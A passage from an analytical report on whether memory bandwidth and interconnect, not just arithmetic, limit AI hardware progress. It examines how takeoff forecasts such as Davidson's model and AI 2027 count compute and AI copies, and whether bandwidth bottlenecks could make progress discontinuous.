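Finally, software can make up for a lack of bandwidth. *Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs* (Fan, Weng and Li, 2026) describes three exchanges: more computation for less data transfer, more data transfer for less memory, and more memory for less computation. Speculative decoding is an example of the first. But in the earlier example, extra arithmetic could cut the reading of weights by at most a factor of five, and a limit like this is typical of complementary inputs.

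Other software, such as DeepSeek's compressed caches, reduces memory traffic without adding arithmetic, which has the same effect as faster memory. In the example, if software also halved the bytes per token every two years, useful bandwidth would grow 3.2× in that time instead of 1.6×, slightly faster than arithmetic. Arithmetic would then be the slowest input, unless software also reduced the operations per token. This seems to me the most serious objection, because the theory could still be right but it would be unclear which input is slowest.

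### Measuring the elasticity

If relative prices and costs were known, the elasticity would follow from

σ = 1 − ln(change in cost ratio) ÷ ln(change in price ratio)

By Epoch's figures, the ratio of memory cost to logic cost rose by a factor of about 1.30. If the price changed by a factor of 1.73 over seven quarters, as in the example, the elasticity would be about 0.5. This only illustrates the method, because the price change is invented. Rounding in Epoch's percentages alone allows an elasticity from about 0.35 to 0.7. The formula also assumes that AI models didn't come to need more memory for other reasons, but they did.

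A better test needs a price change unrelated to what the models need. The memory price spike of 2026 may provide one. If designers respond by putting less memory on each chip, as Nvidia reportedly considered for the Rubin Ultra, researchers could use the size of the cut to help estimate the elasticity. Separate prices for each resource would also help. *Agora* (2025) proposes charging GPU customers for the resources they use instead of by the hour, and finds that AI workloads use these resources in very different proportions. Under that scheme, researchers could see how customers change their software when bandwidth gets more expensive.

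Another approach is to run the same program on many chips, as *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) did with particle-physics software on ten GPUs. The study found that throughput rose with computing capacity to the power 0.59 and with memory bandwidth to the power 0.28, so doubling capacity would raise throughput by 51% and doubling bandwidth would raise it by 21%. But a formula that multiplies powers always has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so the researchers assumed the elasticity rather than measuring it. The model in the 2016 talk on supercomputers also fixes the elasticity in advance, at 0.5, because it adds up the time spent on each resource.

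Researchers could avoid both assumptions by fitting the general formula to AI workloads. The H100 and H200 would be useful to compare because they differ in memory but not in peak arithmetic, and the H20 would add a chip with far less arithmetic. The result would still apply only to existing software. Over several years, developers can redesign their models, and operators can move each job to the chip that suits it best. Matching jobs to chips may help a lot, since supercomputer programs differ by a factor of a hundred or more in what they need from the hardware, according to the talk.

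Economists have measured elasticities of substitution for other inputs; Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. There seems to be no published estimate for arithmetic and bandwidth in AI. For existing programs, the way chips work makes a value below 0.5 likely. Over a decade the value is probably higher, and the cost shares are only weak evidence that it stays below one.

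## How takeoff models treat memory and interconnect

In a takeoff model, chips train the AI and then run copies of it to do useful work. Arithmetic limits most pretraining, so FLOP is a reasonable measure of training. Running copies involves a lot of decode, where memory and interconnect matter more, but most takeoff models measure both uses in FLOP.

### Early proposals to measure more than arithmetic

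AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) proposed comparing brains and computers by how fast they move information internally. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. In this supercomputer benchmark, a program searches a large random network of points, and the score is the number of connections, or edges, it follows per second. A brain can't run the benchmark, but its neurons resemble the points and its synapses the edges, so

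TEPS of a brain = number of synapses × signals per synapse per second

If the brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses and each carries 0.1 to 2 signals per second, it performs 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best computer on the TEPS benchmark in 2014 scored 23 trillion. AI Impacts estimated that brain-level performance cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and guessed that the price would fall to $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028.

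AI Impacts chose this measure partly because researchers can estimate how many signals neurons send, but can't easily count the brain's operations without knowing how it represents its computations. It also expected communication to become a bottleneck as computers grew, because the number of connections rises faster than the number of processors. Custom chips seemed likely to speed up arithmetic more than communication.

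The choice of metric can greatly change the estimate of how many H100s it takes to match a human brain. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of a 2023 study by Tom Davidson, uses a standard estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which is about the 16-bit peak of one H100. If a computer also had to read one byte from memory for every signal between neurons, it would need the memory bandwidth of 5 to 190 H100s. The one byte is only an illustration, and many copies of the same brain could share some of the memory reads.

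TEPS itself is a poor metric for language models. The benchmark makes a computer access unpredictable places in memory, whereas a chip in decode mostly reads long, predictable blocks of weights, so a chip could be good at one and bad at the other.

Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) divided hardware metrics into logic, memory and interconnect. It classed memory capacity as memory, but memory bandwidth as interconnect, along with the links between chips. Heim concluded that chips had a "processing overhang", meaning that they could do arithmetic faster than their memory and links could supply the data. He advised forecasters to adjust peak performance for utilization and to watch memory bandwidth more closely. But the forecasting model he discussed had only one hardware metric, FLOP/s per dollar.

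### From research spending to effective compute

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used the brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then forecast when a developer could afford that much. The hardware part of the forecast extended the past trend in FLOP per dollar, with a doubling every 2.5 years. The calculation has no separate variable for memory or interconnect, so the forecast implicitly assumes that they keep up or that developers can work around them.

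Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced the fixed trend with one that depends on research spending. In Davidson's fit to historical data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The result goes into this equation:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

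More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, including hardware and software research, which raises effective compute further. Davidson's best guess is that AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36, using 2020 algorithms. In the median simulation, AI took about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of these tasks to being able to automate all of them.

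The main text of Davidson's summary doesn't mention memory bandwidth or links between chips. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists capital, labour and effective compute as the inputs to AI research and the wider economy, so it combines all AI hardware into one quantity. If Nvidia's research makes memory faster but leaves peak arithmetic speed and price unchanged, this measure shows no progress.

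This may have little effect on takeoff speed. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, splits the growth of effective compute into three sources. The table converts the slides' figures into yearly growth factors.

| Source of growth | Last decade | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 3.2× | 2.0× |
| Cheaper computation | 1.3× | 1.6× |
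| Better algorithms | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| Total | 10× | 20× |

In the slides, the median gap between 20% and full automation is about 3,200-fold. With growth of 20× a year, crossing it takes 2.7 years. If memory stopped cheaper arithmetic from helping at all, growth would fall to about 13× a year and the crossing would take 3.2 years. Better algorithms account for most of the growth, so even a large error in the hardware trend adds only about six months. This simple calculation ignores that slower memory would also reduce the number of AI researchers available to improve the algorithms.

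Hardware and software may not combine by multiplication either. A reviewer of Davidson's study argued in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that better algorithms can help more at larger scales. For example, the reviewer said the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older kind of network, would grow about 150-fold between training runs of 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP. An error of that size is larger than most of the hardware corrections below, though it is unrelated to memory.

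### Counting copies of an AI

The number of AI copies that can run depends on what each one needs from the hardware. Davidson's full report divides the available FLOP/s by the FLOP/s needed to run one AI. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) divides OpenAI's estimated token output by the number of tokens that match a day of human work. Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model of AI automation, uses an inference compute budget. AI 2027's compute forecast instead uses memory bandwidth.

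| Model | How hardware becomes output | Memory and links |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per AI | No separate term |
| Denain and colleagues | FLOP × utilization ÷ FLOP per token | Included in utilization |
| GATE | Inference computation ÷ computation per task | Could affect the cost of a task |
| AI 2027 | Memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token | Bandwidth counted, links assumed fast enough |

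Denain and colleagues point out that the computation needed to run an AI in GATE can vary substantially between tasks. A modeller could therefore assign more FLOP to long-context tasks, though that figure would still combine extra arithmetic with time spent waiting for memory.

Davidson's full report also makes some allowance for utilization. It calculates that running a human brain would cost about $10 an hour on ten rented A100s, each delivering 10^14 FLOP/s, or about a third of its 16-bit peak. That utilization is realistic for training, but it is often lower for decode.

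Denain and colleagues assumed 5 to 30% utilization for inference. They estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. They also estimated output from the number and length of ChatGPT messages and got about 20 trillion. Such usage figures already include the effects of slow memory and links, so the agreement somewhat supports the assumed utilization.

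Converting tokens into workers was much less certain. If a worker thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens a day, OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers. But on software tasks timed by METR, a group that tests AI systems, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day of human work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks the AI could already do.

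A utilization factor can correct a count for one date, but a forecast that keeps the factor fixed will be wrong if utilization changes. Suppose decode uses 15% of peak arithmetic today, and arithmetic then improves 3.0× and memory bandwidth 1.6× every two years, the rates Gholami and colleagues measured. If the workload didn't change, utilization would fall to 8% after two years and below 1% after ten. Utilization can also rise. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown faster than their total arithmetic since 2022, so a fixed factor may recently have been too pessimistic.

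### A FLOP count with a memory limit

The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes an example in which Davidson counts AI researchers by FLOP. A developer trains a human-level AI with 10^32 FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of that computing power to run copies that do software research. Each copy needs 10^16 FLOP/s, so the developer can run about 100 million copies.

Davidson assumes that doubling the quality of AI software would by then take 4 million researcher-years. That is about half a month of work for 100 million researchers, though Davidson's figure is roughly one month.

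The calculation assumes that a chip does as many operations per second running the AI as training it. To check this, suppose all the chips are H100s. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B reached about 40% of the 16-bit peak, or 400 trillion operations per second per chip. For decode, we can use the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits on a full server of eight H100s. With 10,000-token contexts, each chip does at most about 300 trillion operations per second.

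That example assumed the chips read memory at full speed. Epoch AI fitted its inference model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, and found that the chips reached only about 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. That figure also reflects time spent sending data between GPUs, which the inference model didn't represent separately. The table applies the 30% figure to Davidson's example.

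| | Operations per second per H100 | AI researchers | Time to double software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's assumption | 400 trillion | 100 million | 0.5 months |
| 10,000-token contexts, full bandwidth | 300 trillion | 76 million | 0.6 months |
| 10,000-token contexts, 30% of bandwidth | 91 trillion | 23 million | 2 months |
| 100,000-token contexts, 30% of bandwidth | 22 trillion | 5.5 million | 9 months |

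At first, memory bandwidth hardly changes the number of AI researchers the developer can run, because the example compares 16-bit training with 8-bit decode. Decode at 15% of the 8-bit peak does about as much arithmetic as training at 30% of the 16-bit peak. Long contexts and delays on real servers cause the large reductions. With both included, the developer can run one-eighteenth as many researchers, and software takes most of a year to double.

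An 18-fold reduction is probably near the upper end for a well-run service. The example uses an ordinary KV cache, and a compressed cache like DeepSeek's would remove much of the loss at long contexts. Reading new text also uses the arithmetic units better than writing does. But AI researchers would probably work through long tasks with a lot of earlier material in their contexts, so the last row is not an unusual case.

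The reduction matters more if human-level AI turns out to take little computation to train. Davidson's best guess is that it takes 10^36 FLOP, and a developer with that much computing power could run about 10 trillion copies. An 18-fold reduction would still leave over 500 billion. But at 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the training computation would run only about 10,000 copies, or about 500 with the memory limit. Davidson already notes that below this level a developer might not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which makes this case more relevant than it seemed in 2023.

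### How AI 2027 counts bandwidth

AI 2027 measures the world's chips by total processing performance, the measure from the export rules, and expresses it in H100-equivalents. It uses memory bandwidth instead when the chips are running AI researchers.

The forecast then assumes that by 2027 the leading company uses an inference chip of its own design, with 100 times the processing performance of an H100 and 200 times its memory bandwidth. A Rubin has 8.8 times the processing performance of an H100 but only 5.3 times the bandwidth, based on AI 2027's figure of 3.6 TB/s for an H100. The hypothetical chip therefore has more than three times as much bandwidth per unit of processing performance as a Rubin.

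In the first quarter of 2027, the company runs 300,000 copies of its AI at an average of 230 tokens per second. If it instead had Rubins with the same total processing performance, it would have about 30% of the bandwidth. With batch sizes and everything else unchanged, the copies would run at about 70 tokens per second.

The company could make up the difference by using more chips. AI 2027 assigns only 6% of the company's computation to running AI researchers, and restoring their original speed would raise that share to about 20%. That would leave less for experiments, which are already the scarcer resource in the scenario.

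The assumption that memory would improve was fairly reasonable. AI 2027 forecast that a larger version of Rubin would have 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth in 2027, and the ordinary Rubin reached that in 2026. The forecast for 16-bit arithmetic was too high, at 6 PFLOP/s instead of 4.

The treatment of interconnect is weaker than that of memory. AI 2027 calculates two extremes for a model with 10 trillion weights at 4 bits each. With 440 users on one inference chip, the chip reads 16 TB per step and generates 45 tokens per second per user. With ten users on ten chips, the chips together read only 5.3 TB per step and generate 1,350 tokens per second per user, "assuming sufficient interconnect". AI 2027 says that it doesn't fully model communication between chips, but that doing so is unlikely to change the results significantly.

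Latency makes the faster extreme of 1,350 tokens per second doubtful, because it allows only 0.74 milliseconds per token. The model has 250 layers, and with four exchanges per layer, as in Erdil's model of decode, the chips must exchange results 1,000 times per token. If each exchange took one hop of one microsecond, the exchanges alone would take one millisecond. With two hops through a switch, the delay would add two milliseconds per token and cut the speed to about 365 tokens per second. The average would fall from 230 to about 160, and the slow extreme only from 45 to 41.

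Speculative decoding, which AI 2027 doesn't count, could recover much of this speed, and shorter links inside a very large chip would also help. Still, the estimate of how fast the AI thinks depends on link latency as well as memory bandwidth.

### Whether computation limits AI researchers

Another debate about takeoff uses the word "bottleneck" for a different pair of inputs, computation and researchers. AI researchers need computation for experiments, so if the two inputs are complements, millions of extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. If they are good substitutes, the researchers could make up for the lack of chips by choosing better experiments or doing more theory.

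Davidson uses the same constant-elasticity formula that the previous section applied to arithmetic and bandwidth. The best guess for its parameter ρ is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.67. If AI automates a share x of research tasks, total research input then rises by

at least 1 ÷ (1 − x) and at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

Automating half the tasks would therefore speed up research between 2 and 8 times. Research would go twice as fast if human researchers concentrated on the remaining tasks, but a speedup of 8 times would require an unlimited number of AIs on the automated ones. In Davidson's model, computation for experiments also limits software research, playing the role that laboratories and machines have in hardware research.

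Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation in 2025, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their first model gave about 2.6, which would make the two good substitutes. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and it gave about zero. Data from four companies can't show which model is right, and the two results imply very different takeoffs.

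Neither estimate measures how well memory bandwidth can replace arithmetic, because this debate treats computation as a single input that combines arithmetic, memory and interconnect. Researchers might substitute easily for computation even if a chip can't use more arithmetic without more bandwidth, and the reverse is also possible. The two questions are connected in practice because reinforcement learning experiments spend much of their time in decode, so slow memory would reduce the number of experiments a company could run even if its total FLOP/s kept growing.

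AI 2027 treats experiments as a tighter limit than the number of AI researchers. Its leading company raises the share of computation used for experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. The share used to run AI researchers stays at 6% because the company already has plenty of them, and running more would leave less computation for their experiments.

### Why modellers use a single index

FLOP is easy to combine with other quantities. In Davidson's equation, the growth rates of software, FLOP per dollar and spending add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Separate terms for memory and interconnect would need their own price trends, returns to research and elasticities, and there is little data for most of these. Heim considers computation easier to quantify than talent, algorithms or data, despite the problems of measuring it.

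An error by a constant factor also doesn't affect a growth rate. If chips always reach 30% of their peak, an estimate that assumes peak performance gets the number of copies wrong by a constant factor but gets its growth right. AI 2027 justifies its use of H100-equivalents on similar grounds, calling processing performance most relevant to training but also a strong proxy for inference.

Epoch AI found some support for this in May 2026. In its projections, the world's inference capacity grew at close to 3.4× a year for both short and long contexts, the same rate as arithmetic. But those projections left out the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that with links included, capacity for agentic work grew nearly twice as much in a year as 8-bit arithmetic, so the error was not constant.

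Other uncertainties are also much larger than an 18-fold error in the number of copies. Davidson's plausible range for the gap between 20% and full automation runs from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million. This is a good reason to leave memory out of a first model, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a forecast of how many AI researchers a particular company can run next year, where the error would matter a great deal.

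Heim suggested using measured training times from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group, to track how fast hardware improves on real AI work. These times reflect the effects of memory, interconnect and software without requiring a separate model of each. When he wrote, though, they went back only to 2017, while records of arithmetic speed and price cover many decades.

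## Whether a better metric changes the argument from smooth progress

Takeoff models use hardware trends to estimate dates and numbers of AI workers. The same trends also support a simpler argument, that hardware will not make AI suddenly leap ahead. It has three premises:

1. FLOP/s per dollar rises smoothly.
2. The computation that developers can use rises in line with FLOP/s per dollar.
3. The capability of AI rises in line with usable computation.

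AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses whether progress might jump around the arrival of AGI, meaning AI about as capable as a human at most intellectual work. Some people expect extra hardware to improve AI far more than its cost would suggest. AI Impacts replies that developers would be unlikely to leave such a cheap improvement until last. For extra hardware to cause a jump, the opportunity to use it would have to appear suddenly, which AI Impacts saw no particular reason to expect.

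A memory bottleneck could be a reason to expect a break from smooth progress. If chips can do far more arithmetic than their memory can supply with data, removing the bottleneck would suddenly make the unused capacity usable.

### Whether smoothness depends on the metric

If memory or links set the limit, the argument depends on their improving smoothly too. The longest records come from Koh and Magee (2008), *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, which restates results from their 2006 study. That study divided information technology into storing, moving and processing information and tracked the best performance in each. The doubling times in the table are derived from their growth rates.

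| Function | Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Information per volume | 1880–2004 | 20.8% | 3.7 years |
| Storing | Information per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26.2% | 3.0 years |
| Moving | Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 18.9% | 4.0 years |
| Moving | Bandwidth per cable length per dollar | 1850–2004 | 19.1% | 4.0 years |
| Processing | Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 36.8% | 2.2 years |
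| Processing | Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 30.9% | 2.6 years |

The doubling times for calculation and bandwidth are close to the 2.3 and 4.1 years that Epoch AI found for the arithmetic and memory bandwidth of AI chips. The match is partly luck, since long-distance cables have little in common with HBM, but it suggests that processing has been outpacing communication for more than a century.

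Koh and Magee found no jumps in capability, even when one technology replaced another. By their measures, progress in bandwidth is as smooth as progress in calculation, though its speed differs.

However, their series can't rule out small steps. At 18.9% a year, bandwidth would have grown by more than eleven orders of magnitude over the period. On a logarithmic chart of that growth, a 2.4× step such as B200 to Rubin would take up about 3% of the height. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) explains that such long-run rates describe a whole field of technology rather than single companies or product generations, and that short stretches are noisy.

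The growth rates may also change. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, reanalysed the six series and rejected a constant growth rate for all of them. Progress had sped up, but they couldn't tell whether the rate had risen gradually or changed abruptly from one value to another.

Researchers may also favour measures that give tidy trends. In *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) counts more than 40 long-run cases of roughly exponential progress, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year. Magee recommends measures that divide an output by a constraint such as weight or cost, partly because they simplify the patterns. FLOP/s per dollar is a measure of this kind.

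Delay has improved much less smoothly than bandwidth. Besides the jump from the 1858 telegraph cable, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* lists two more, from Columbus's second voyage in 1493 and a second cable in 1866, each equal to over a thousand years of progress at past rates. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of ten years or more in total Atlantic bandwidth between 1956 and 2018. AI Impacts says that page contains uncorrected errors that probably don't affect this conclusion. Smoothness therefore depends on the metric, and link latency is one of the limits on how fast an AI can generate text for one user.

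### Whether usable computation follows FLOP/s per dollar

The choice of metric matters most for the second premise, which has already proved weak for long agentic tasks. Inference capacity for these tasks grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×. At that rate, arithmetic would have needed another seven months to reach 4.6×.

*Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) proposes a more inclusive unit based on information theory, because FLOP counts no longer capture the variety of number formats and chip designs. Such a unit might help, but how much of a chip's capacity a developer can use also depends on the workload, and FLOP/s per dollar can misrepresent this in three ways.

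**The hardware that limits AI capability may improve smoothly, but more slowly than the metric a forecaster uses.** Suppose a forecaster expects some ability to arrive when computation per chip has grown a hundredfold. If computation doubles every 2.3 years, this takes about 15 years. If the ability instead depends on a hundredfold increase in memory bandwidth, which doubles every 4.1 years, it takes about 27. The ability then arrives 12 years later than forecast, but without a sudden jump in progress.

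The real limit on AI capability may rise in steps, as memory bandwidth per chip already does. FLOP/s per dollar might then give the right average growth over a decade but not show when the gains arrive. However, these steps have been small so far, and the next generation of chips is usually known in advance.

A bottleneck in memory bandwidth or interconnect may leave arithmetic capacity unused. This is the most serious problem for the argument from smooth progress, because the unused capacity builds up on chips that developers already own, and removing the bottleneck could release it all at once.

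### How much idle arithmetic there is to release

The roofline sets a limit on the release. If memory limits a chip and its utilization is u, then raising bandwidth by a factor of k, or reducing the bytes per operation by the same factor, speeds up the work by

the smaller of k and 1/u

A chip at 10% utilization therefore becomes ten times faster with ten times the bandwidth. A hundred times the bandwidth makes it no faster than that, because its arithmetic units are already fully busy.

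In the earlier example of eight H100s serving 347 users with 10,000-token contexts, each decode step takes 23.8 milliseconds. Almost all of that time is spent reading KV caches, and the chips use about 15% of their peak arithmetic. If new software made the caches 20 times smaller without changing the number of operations, reading the weights and caches would take 3.7 milliseconds, and the server would be 6.5 times faster. Removing the caches altogether would make almost no further difference, because the arithmetic would still take 3.6 milliseconds.

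Better memory, links or software could raise the throughput of a training run at 40% utilization by at most a factor of 2.5. Decode for a single user on the same eight chips uses only 0.4% of peak, which in theory leaves room for a 250-fold gain, but operators can already achieve much of that gain by serving more users at once.

The possible gain from relieving a bandwidth bottleneck grows when arithmetic outpaces bandwidth. For this model at 10,000-token contexts and very large batches, the largest possible gain is 5.9× on an H100 and 9× on a Rubin. If arithmetic had outpaced bandwidth at the rates Gholami and colleagues measured, the H100 figure would have grown to about 21× in four years. A large jump is therefore more likely the longer engineers take to relieve the bottleneck.

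How suddenly idle arithmetic becomes usable depends on whether new hardware or new software relieves the bottleneck. HBM is part of the chip's package, so owners can't add bandwidth to chips they already have. They have to buy new ones, and the gain arrives only as fast as those chips are delivered. New software can run on every chip within days, so a sudden gain would most likely come from software.

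AI Impacts' general reply to scenarios like this is that a slightly worse version usually comes first. Larger batches, grouped-query attention, lower precision and speculative decoding have each used some of the idle arithmetic capacity, so no single improvement can use all of it. The reply is only partly convincing here, because DeepSeek's cache shrank 20-fold between two of its main models. DeepSeek had published its earlier compression methods, but a company that kept such work private could surprise everyone else.

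The limit of 1/u assumes that each token takes the same number of operations, so software that reduces the operations per token can exceed it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, uses about 35 times less arithmetic on weights than a dense model of its size. Such gains come from better algorithms rather than from using idle capacity, so no hardware metric would include them.

### How many months a gain is worth

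A tenfold gain sounds large, but AI developers increase their computation very quickly anyway. If computation grows by a factor of g each year, a gain of k is worth

t = ln k ÷ ln g

years of growth. At 4.2× a year, the rate at which training runs were growing in 2024, a 2.4× step is worth about seven months.

The table repeats the calculation with newer growth rates, all from Epoch AI. The rates for training, chip sales and performance per dollar come from its trends page, OpenAI's growth comes from its estimates of chip use, and the growth of the world's stock comes from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

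| What is growing | Growth per year | Worth of a 2.4× step | Worth of a 10× release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 6.5 months | 17 months |
| OpenAI's computing capacity, 2023–2025 | 4.1× | 7 months | 20 months |
| The world's stock of AI chips, 2025 | 3× | 10 months | 25 months |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 11 months | 30 months |
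| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49× | 26 months | 69 months |

OpenAI's growth is probably the best guide to growth at a leading developer, because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. The 5× figure for training is less certain, as Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computation than many outsiders had assumed.

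Growth in computation will probably slow, and each step will then take longer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow little faster than the world total, and a 2.4× step would take ten months if that total grew at its 2025 rate. To sustain growth of 4× a year, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

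Growth in training compute may slow sooner. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4× longer each year and expects this to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster.

The months in the table are probably too high for a developer as a whole, because they treat the gain as an addition to normal growth, which already includes new chips. OpenAI roughly tripled its power capacity each year, and better hardware supplied the rest of its growth. If forecasters already expected a new generation of chips, its arrival doesn't put the developer ahead of the trend they forecast.

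Also, only the memory-limited work speeds up, which is perhaps half of a frontier developer's computation by the rough estimate made earlier (range 28% to 75%). If the mix of work stays the same, making that half ten times faster multiplies total output by only 1.8, equal to about five months of growth at OpenAI's rate (range two and a half to ten months). A developer could gain more by shifting towards the work that had sped up.

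None of these gains comes close to a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. At 4.1× a year, that is a factor of more than a million. Even on the slow trend in performance per dollar, it is about 54-fold.

The same gain can equal very different numbers of years of progress, depending on the baseline. Epoch AI calculated in 2023 that the speed-ups from smaller number formats equalled three to nine years of progress in 32-bit arithmetic. The average gain from 8-bit integers, about 13×, equals eight and a half years on that trend but less than two years at OpenAI's growth rate.

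Analysts should convert a jump in a specification into useful output before converting it into time, as slow-moving quantities show most clearly. Suppose link latency improves by 2% a year and an engineer then halves it. That equals 35 years of progress at the earlier rate, which AI Impacts would call a moderate discontinuity. But by the formula for the fastest possible decode, it would raise one user's speed by only 59%, or about four months of growth at OpenAI's rate.

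### The world's total and a single developer

The usual reply to worries about steps, that the world uses a mixture of old and new chips, is weaker than it was when growth was slow. If a developer's capacity quadruples in a year, three quarters of it is less than a year old at the end of that year, so old chips can't do much to smooth the total.

Staggered deployment accounts for more of the smoothness. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. Installation delays vary, which spreads out a step that a uniform delay would only postpone. CoreWeave, for example, took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

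Production limits also prevent a sudden switch. In December 2026, Nvidia was shipping about 72,000 Rubins a month, with the same combined peak 8-bit performance as about 640,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it quadrupled that during 2026, a month of the world's Rubin production would increase its capacity by only about 9%.

Software gains also make progress smoother when many arrive at different times and companies copy one another. But a large gain that one company keeps to itself would reach all of that company's chips at once, so it could make progress less smooth.

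One developer may also get new hardware before its rivals. Epoch AI finds that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so a few owners largely decide who gets new machines first. A single contract can also suddenly increase a developer's computation. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. That was at most a quarter of Anthropic's capacity, or about two months of growth.

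Small steps can still change the order of the leading developers. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. At OpenAI's growth rate, Anthropic was about three months behind. If Anthropic alone had received a step that made half of its work 2.4× faster, its output would have risen by about 1.4×, nearly enough to close the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in 2025.

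A developer can also concentrate its new chips on one project, such as reinforcement learning. That project could then get the full hardware improvement at once, even if the company's total capacity barely changed. Whether this counts as smooth progress depends on whether the project's capacity or the company's matters more for capability.

### From usable computation to capability

The third premise is about AI research more than hardware, and a better hardware metric does little to support it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that AI systems could become dramatically more capable through software improvements on existing chips. Smooth growth in bandwidth doesn't rule this out any more than smooth growth in FLOP/s does.

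Hardware could still make a software jump larger. AI Impacts thinks that the ability to run many copies of an AI may amplify an existing discontinuity, though it is hard to see how it could start one. Unused arithmetic capacity could also amplify one. If a much more capable model needed the same arithmetic per token as its predecessor but a cache 20 times smaller, its developer could immediately produce up to 6.5 times as many tokens on the servers in the earlier example.
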